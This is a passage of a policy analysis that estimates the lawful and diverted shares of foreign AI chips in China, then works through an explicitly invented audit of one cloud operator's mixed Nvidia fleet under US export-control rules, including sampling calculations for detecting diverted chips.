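Trade statistics give a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Chinese customs and loan records show prices of $264,000 to $450,000 a server, so the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 57,000 to 97,000 chips in eight-GPU machines. National trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. But a gap this size makes the lowest estimates of smuggling hard to believe, since it covers one route and only goods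 declared to Chinese customs as servers.

### Counting chips or counting processing power

ChinaTalk's figures for lawful deliveries and Epoch AI's central estimate of diverted chips imply that 81% of the foreign AI chips that had entered mainland China by the end of 2025 were lawful, but that these made up only 41% of the total processing power, measured in H100 equivalents (H100e).

| Diverted chips assumed | Lawful share of chips | Lawful share of H100e |
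|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, low end | 90% | 61% |
| ChinaTalk, central | 84% | 51% |
| Epoch AI, central | 81% | 41% |
| Epoch AI, high end | 64% | 23% |

The two columns differ because three-quarters of the lawful chips were H20s, at 0.15 H100e each, while smugglers have no reason to take the risk for a slow chip. The diverted chips in Epoch AI's estimate average 1.4 H100e, since about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwell generation. ChinaTalk counts a B200 as 2.5 H100s, though the version sold in eight-chip servers comes to about 2.3.

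H100e is a reasonable unit for training but a poor one for running finished models (inference), where memory speed matters more. By memory speed, China's 1.5 million H20s are worth about 1.8 million H100s. Even if all of Epoch AI's 466,000 diverted chips were B200s, whose memory is 2.4 times as fast as an H100's, they would be worth only 1.1 million. Among foreign chips, then, lawful ones probably supply most of the inference capacity, while diverted ones may well supply most of the training capacity. Similarly, the central estimate in CNAS (2025) is that smuggled chips provided only 6% of the inference capacity China acquired in 2024.

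Licensed H200s have raised the lawful total in 2026, and another 120,000 would bring it to about 583,000 H100e. But none of the three estimates covers diversion in 2026, so it would be wrong to add the new lawful chips while leaving the diverted ones at their 2025 level.

The lawful share depends heavily on whether Chinese-made accelerators count as lawful. ChinaTalk puts them at 904,000 H100e, of which Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C make up about 700,000. If all Chinese accelerators count as lawful, 67% of the mainland's processing power is lawful, using Epoch AI's central estimate of diversion. If the Ascend chips are instead treated as unlawful, following BIS's presumption that their production broke US rules, the share falls to 33%. Moving from one end of Epoch AI's smuggling range to the other changes the share by about as much.

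### Nvidia's half of one percent

After the security firm Lava reported B300s on a Chinese network in October 2026, an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that diversion in recent court cases came to "less than one half of one percent". The figure covers only chips in court cases, and Nvidia did not specify what it was a share of. The spokesperson's comparison with "the ocean of domestic compute China already has" suggests the total computing power inside China, but other readings are possible. Some outlets, including the Russian technology site iXBT, misreported the figure as a claim that smuggled products make up at most 0.5% of China's installed base.

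| Possible base | Size in H100e | Half of one percent |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful foreign chips in China | 463,000 | 2,300 |
| AI computing power in mainland China, late 2026 | 2.6 to 3.6 million | 13,000 to 18,000 |
| AI chips worldwide | About 20 million | 100,000 |

The figure could be about right for one part of the Super Micro case. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers reached China in spring 2025. At $450,000 each, those servers would hold about 9,000 chips, equivalent to 9,000 H100e if they were H100s or about 20,000 if they were B200s. But Epoch AI puts the whole case at 141,000 H100e, or 4% to 5% of the mainland's computing power, and it is only one of several cases.

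Half a percent is too low an estimate of all smuggling on every base in the table, because even Epoch AI's low-end estimate of 294,000 H100e is nearly three times the largest figure in the last column. Lava's own sample doesn't support half a percent either. About 320 of its 4,724 Nvidia GPUs, or 7%, were Blackwells in eight-GPU machines, though the sample is too selective to give a national share.

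Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since sounded less dismissive. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Standard's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. He did not give a number.

### Checking the total against capacity

Subtracting lawful and Chinese-made chips from China's total capacity would in principle show how much of it was diverted, but the errors are too large for the result to be reliable.

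China's official figure for AI computing power was 2,592 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) at the end of September 2026, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). China usually states this total at 16-bit precision, which would make it about 2.6 million H100e. The implied number of chips depends on how each data centre reported its speed, because a brochure figure that assumes sparsity would double the reported speed. The industry ministry gave 2,185 exaflops for the end of June and the state planning commission gave more than 2,450 for the end of July, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Computing power could have grown 12% in a month, but the two agencies more likely counted it differently.

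In a speech, a Chinese official put the national stock at the end of 2025 at 1,590 exaflops, or about 1.6 million H100e. Subtracting ChinaTalk's estimates of lawful and Chinese-made chips leaves roughly 240,000 H100e that could be diverted chips. But ChinaTalk's estimate for Chinese-made chips ranges from 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, and across that range the remainder falls from about 580,000 to about 45,000. The official total may also leave out some smuggled chips, since their owners have reason not to report them.

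Outside observation gives only a minimum for the national stock. The Federal Reserve (2026) plots Chinese AI systems that researchers have verified and treats the result as a lower bound. Electricity supply is not much help either, because published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which reports that spread, counts more than 24 gigawatts. That could power over 10 million H100s, but most of the capacity evidently serves ordinary computers.

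ChinaTalk also estimated the stock from demand. Nick Corvino estimated how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train and serve their models, and reached about 2.8 million H100e including rented chips abroad, almost the same as the supply count. The two authors worked separately and compared results only at the end. Corvino still calls the demand estimate the less precise of the two, and it can't separate lawful chips from diverted ones because both do the same work.

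### The share of computing power abroad

Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad are not part of the mainland stock, but most estimates of "China's compute" include them. In October 2026, an Institute for Progress study estimated that remote access could provide about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The underlying figures are 1 million of 4.6 million H100-equivalents (22%) in 2026 and 2.8 million of 8.8 million (32%) in 2027.

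The share for 2026 agrees well with ChinaTalk's newer model. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from November, puts remote access at about a fifth of China's total, down from more than a third in its April estimate. In the newer model, the share is a third only among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. An analyst who quotes "a third" therefore has to specify the date of the estimate and the total it refers to.

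The forecast for 2027 predates the November rule on remote access. If Chinese companies' rented capacity stayed at 1 million H100e and nothing replaced the lost growth, the share would be about 14%. BIS had already held back some of the expansion by returning, without a decision, applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. But a generous reading of the exemption for recommender systems could let much of the growth continue. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites with likely Chinese tenants in Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from one short-video company, probably ByteDance.

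Many of these rented chips may be lawful, but counting them in China's lawful stock would be misleading because renting them did not require exporting them to China.

### Conclusions common to the estimates

By number, most of the foreign AI chips that entered mainland China by the end of 2025 were lawful. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's estimate, there were 1.1 million diverted chips and nearly 2 million lawful ones. Lawful chips would still be the majority if the H20 count were off by a fairly large amount. The least certain part of that count is the price.

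Diverted chips make up a much larger share of the processing power than of the units. ChinaTalk's low-end figure is the smallest in either estimate that runs to the end of 2025, and even with that figure, diverted chips provide about 30% of the foreign processing power on the mainland. Licensed chips were a negligible part of the total until the summer of 2026 and are still the smallest of the three groups.

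Estimates of the lawful share of the foreign processing power run from 23% at Epoch AI's high end to about 70% at ChinaTalk's low end. Some of the analysts' central figures are above half and others are below, so it is unclear whether most of it is lawful.

### One company's racks

A national share averages over very different buyers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance bought H20s by the hundred thousand while sales were allowed. Dealers told The New York Times about orders of 200 or 300 smuggled chips, and one described an order of 2,000. The lawful share could be zero at a small cloud company that bought only from such dealers and 100% at a large one that bought only from Nvidia's partners, so the national figure of 81% would be wrong for both.

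A chip's model name is much better evidence of whether it is lawful than the national share is. Nearly every H20 from before April 2025 is lawful, and a B200 on the mainland almost certainly is not. The national share is useful mainly for A100s, which entered China both lawfully and through smuggling. Comparing the 198,000 lawful deliveries with the 30,000 to 45,000 smuggled A100s that the Epoch AI and CNAS figures imply for 2024 gives odds of better than four to one that an undocumented A100 entered lawfully. But those odds assume a chip drawn at random from the whole country, so they don't apply to an A100 that its owner bought from a Shenzhen dealer in 2024.

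National totals may also assign a chip to the wrong company. Epoch AI tracks who owns AI chips, not who uses them, and most leading AI developers train on someone else's machines. The smuggled servers in a cloud company's data centre may belong to a leasing firm, and a table of owners would then not list those chips under the cloud company.

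## A worked assessment of one mixed fleet

The site, operator, chips and paperwork in this section are invented, but the rules and published findings are real. Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants a loan against 10,000 Nvidia chips in about 1,250 servers, and in early December 2026 it lets the lender's assessor into the building. Few real operators would allow this.

The assessor sorts the chips by model and source, because each batch has to pass a different test.

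| Batch | Chips | Lawful if | Ask first for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1,500 | Exported before 26 August 2022, with no new user since | Serial numbers, to match with the import papers |
| H800 bought abroad | 2,500 | Exported before 23 October 2023, with no new user since | Air waybills |
| H800 bought in China in 2025 | 500 | BIS licensed the sale, or the operator was already using them | Records of who ran the servers before the sale |
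| H20 | 5,000 | Exported before 9 April 2025, and not for a supercomputer | Air waybills and the network plan |
| H200 | 300 | A BIS licence covers this company | The exporter's written notice of the licence conditions |
| B300 | 200 | BIS licensed them | The licence |

### Matching the papers

The operator offers a March 2021 invoice for 1,500 A100s, but the A100s in its fleet may not be the ones on the invoice. The assessor therefore compares the serial numbers of the A100s in the fleet with the packing lists from the 2021 import, and finds that 1,420 match and 80 do not.

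Some mismatches are normal because failed chips get replaced. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 1,500 would have needed just under 40 replacements since March 2021. But CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) guessed that about 5% of A100s in heavy use fail each year, which would mean more than 400 replacements. Failure rates can't establish whether 80 mismatches are suspicious, and the operator has no repair tickets. The original seller may not have records, since US exporters have to keep them for only five years. The 80 chips are unresolved, and the other 1,420 are legacy stock.

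The operator's first evidence for the 2,500 H800s is a purchase order from June 2023, well before the cut-off. But CNAS reported in October 2023 that new orders for chips just under the limits were taking more than half a year to arrive, so a June order could easily have shipped in December, after the cut-off. The waybills, however, are dated August and September 2023, and the serial numbers match, so these chips are legacy.

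The operator bought the 500 H800s in 2025 from another Chinese company. The seller has supplied its own customs declaration from July 2023, and every serial number matches. This proves that the seller imported the chips lawfully, but its sale to the operator was an in-country transfer made without the required licence.

The installation log shows the servers arriving in May 2025, so the 500 chips are diverted. The operator would have a defence if it had already been running the servers on lease from the seller, because the 2025 contract would then have changed the owner but arguably not the end user.

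The operator's proof of payment for the H20s, from February 2025, does not prove that Nvidia shipped them before the cut-off. The waybills, dated June 2024 to March 2025, are much better evidence.

The assessor also has to rule out that the H20s form a supercomputer. At 44 teraflops each, 5,000 H20s total 220 petaflops, over the limit of 200. But the network plan shows two unconnected clusters of 2,500, each with 110 petaflops, or 185 in Nvidia's faster TF32 format. Both figures are below the limit, so the H20s are legacy.

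The B300s come with a Shenzhen dealer's invoice and a valid warranty, and they pass Nvidia's authenticity check, but this shows only that they are genuine. They have no known export licence, so they are diverted regardless of who owns them.

### The H200s and the other company's licence

The H200s have a genuine BIS licence, a US laboratory certificate and a Chinese customs declaration from September 2026, and the serial numbers match throughout. But the licence names a company in Suzhou as the ultimate consignee, and the chips are in the operator's data hall.

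Under BIS's *Issuance of licenses*, a licence covers only the items, end uses and parties described in the application. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that a licence does not authorise a resale unless the applicant asked for one. A name that differs from the one on the licence is not always a breach, though, because the regulation allows several changes without a new licence.

| Explanation | Result |
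|---|---|
| The licence also lists the operator, by name and location, as an approved end user | Licensed, unless a condition forbids the transfer |
| The Suzhou company still owns and uses the servers, and only rents space here | Probably licensed, since a consignee may change its address within the same country |
| The Suzhou company has changed its name to the operator's | Licensed only if BIS approved the new name and the ownership is the same |
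| The operator bought the servers from the Suzhou company | Diverted |

If the Suzhou company only rents space, the assessor should still check the licence conditions, because BIS approved the sale after reading a description of security at the consignee's premises. The move may have made that description wrong.

The quickest test is to ask the operator for its notice of the licence conditions. BIS requires the exporter to send the conditions in writing to the parties they apply to, so an approved end user should have a copy. The operator has none and describes the Suzhou company only as "a partner". The status of the 300 H200s is unresolved, but they were probably diverted. The operator is also unlikely to get permission now, because transfers of these chips within China still face a presumption of denial (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026).

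### How many chips to check

The assessor checks all 1,080 problem chips: the 80 A100s, the 500 resold H800s, the H200s and the B300s. For the other 8,920, the assessor can use a random sample to test whether the operator's list of serial numbers is accurate.

If a share *d* of the chips is diverted, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* checks all miss with probability (1 − *d*)ⁿ. So:

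Chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

For 2% diverted and 149 checks, this gives 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ = 0.951, or about 95%. CNAS rearranged the formula to find how many checks an inspector needs for a chosen probability *p*:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *d*)

With *p* = 0.95 and *d* = 0.02, *n* is 148.3, which rounds up to 149. The size of the fleet barely affects this number. CNAS calculated that 229 checks would give a 90% chance of detecting at least one of 10,000 smuggled chips among a million.

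The formula is an approximation, because an inspector who has checked a chip will not draw it again. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, set out the exact version that nuclear inspectors use:

Chance of finding at least one = 1 − C(*N* − *r*, *n*) ÷ C(*N*, *n*)

*N* is the number of items, *r* is the number of bad ones, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 200 of 10,000 chips were diverted, checking 149 chips at random gives a 95.2% chance of finding at least one diverted chip.

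Nuclear inspectors also group similar items and sample each group separately, and the assessor has good reason to do the same. If 50 of the 2,500 H800s were false and the rest of the fleet was genuine, 149 checks spread over the whole fleet would find at least one of the 50 only about 53% of the time. Checking 149 from each of the three large batches, or 447 in all, restores the 95% chance of detection for each batch.

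The assessor must also draw individual chips at random. Opening 19 servers and reading all eight chips in each gives 152 checks and is much less work. But if the diverted chips fill whole servers, those 152 checks amount to only 19 independent ones, and the chance of finding any diverted chips falls to 32%.

A check must also be able to identify a diverted chip. Nvidia's register would show a lawful first sale for all 500 resold H800s, so looking them up there would not reveal the diversion. If checks identify only half of the diverted chips they cover, the 95% chance of finding at least one falls to 78%, and the assessor needs 299 checks to restore it.

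Reading serial numbers from the labels would be even less reliable. Prosecutors say the staged stock in the Super Micro case consisted of non-working replicas with manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. The assessor should therefore read each serial number from a running chip, using software the operator does not control.

If all 447 checks are clean, up to 2% of each batch could still be false without making that result very surprising. That is about 28 A100s, 50 H800s and 100 H20s. Sampling cannot prove that none are false, and NAPPO, a North American plant-health body, gives the same limit for pest inspections.

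### Chips left off the list

The calculation works only if the diverted chips are on the list from which the assessor draws the sample. An operator with 200 B300s has an obvious reason to leave them off and submit a list of 9,800 chips.

B300s make up 2% of the fleet, so 149 random checks across the building would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Checks drawn from the operator's list would find none, even if they covered all 9,800 chips on it, because the list omits the B300s. Auditors have the same problem with money owed to a company. The PCAOB, which regulates the auditors of US public companies, has warned that confirming recorded debts cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded ones.

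The assessor needs a list that the operator did not write, which BIS cannot easily supply. Its export records show cumulative shipments, not what is on a site today, and US rules do not generally require companies to keep inventory logs, according to Avellar and Grunewald. The assessor can instead count the servers first and then pick some at random, as Grunewald recommends in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. Here the assessor would count 25 more servers than the inventory shows, and could then number every rack position and draw the sample from those numbers.

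The extra servers probably would not show up on the electricity bill. At 10 kilowatts or a little more each, 25 of them would add only a few per cent to the load of a site this size. A count would also miss any B300s in a different building, so the written finding should list the rooms the assessor entered.

### The written finding

A finding should give the scope, the result for each batch, the confidence and the evidence that would change it. This one could read:

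The assessor visited both server halls from 1 to 4 December 2026, counted every server, compared all serial numbers with the operator's papers and checked 447 other randomly chosen chips. The finding does not cover any other building.

| Chips | Finding | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,420 A100 | Legacy | High | Forged import papers, or a change of user |
| 80 A100 | Unresolved | None either way | Purchase or repair records |
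| 2,500 H800 | Legacy | High | Forged waybills, or a change of user |
| 500 H800 | Diverted | High | A BIS licence, or proof that the operator ran them before the sale |
| 5,000 H20 | Legacy | High | A link joining the two clusters |
| 300 H200 | Unresolved | Diversion likely | A licence naming the operator as an end user |
| 200 B300 | Diverted | Near certain | A BIS licence |

Altogether 8,920 chips are legacy, 700 are diverted and 380 are unresolved. The diverted chips are 7% of the fleet but have about 23% of its processing power, mainly because of the B300s.

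The confidence levels stay the same for every reader, but the advice changes. For a supplier that has been maintaining the servers, the finding might read:

The 700 diverted chips should not be serviced, and work on the 380 unresolved chips should stop until the operator accounts for them. The 8,920 legacy chips are lawful where they are, but each part or update should be checked for a licence requirement. The B300s should be treated as a red flag for any new order.

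A cautious supplier might well drop the customer altogether.

The lender has a harder decision. General Prohibition Ten can apply to a lender that did not know of a violation but should have, according to Crowell's *New BIS Guidance Continues Trend of Enhanced EAR Compliance Expectations*, and this lender will have read the finding. Even the legacy chips are poor collateral, because selling them to another Chinese company after a default would be an in-country transfer.

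The lender should lend nothing against the 1,080 diverted or unresolved chips. It should assume that it could not lawfully resell the A100s and H800s in China, and take legal advice on the H20s. It should base the loan on what the legacy chips earn, not on their resale price.

The sampling results are of little use to a prosecutor, who needs facts about particular chips and people. The H200s are worth investigating because, under BIS's regulations, a false statement in the licence application would void the licence from the day it was issued.

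Two hundred B300s with the attached serial numbers were running at this site on 3 December 2026. BIS should certify whether it ever licensed them. The assessor does not know who exported them, by what route, or what the exporter knew. The 2025 contract names the buyer and seller of the 500 H800s but does not show that either knew the sale needed a licence. The assessor still needs to obtain the H200 application and compare the end users it names with the company now running the chips.
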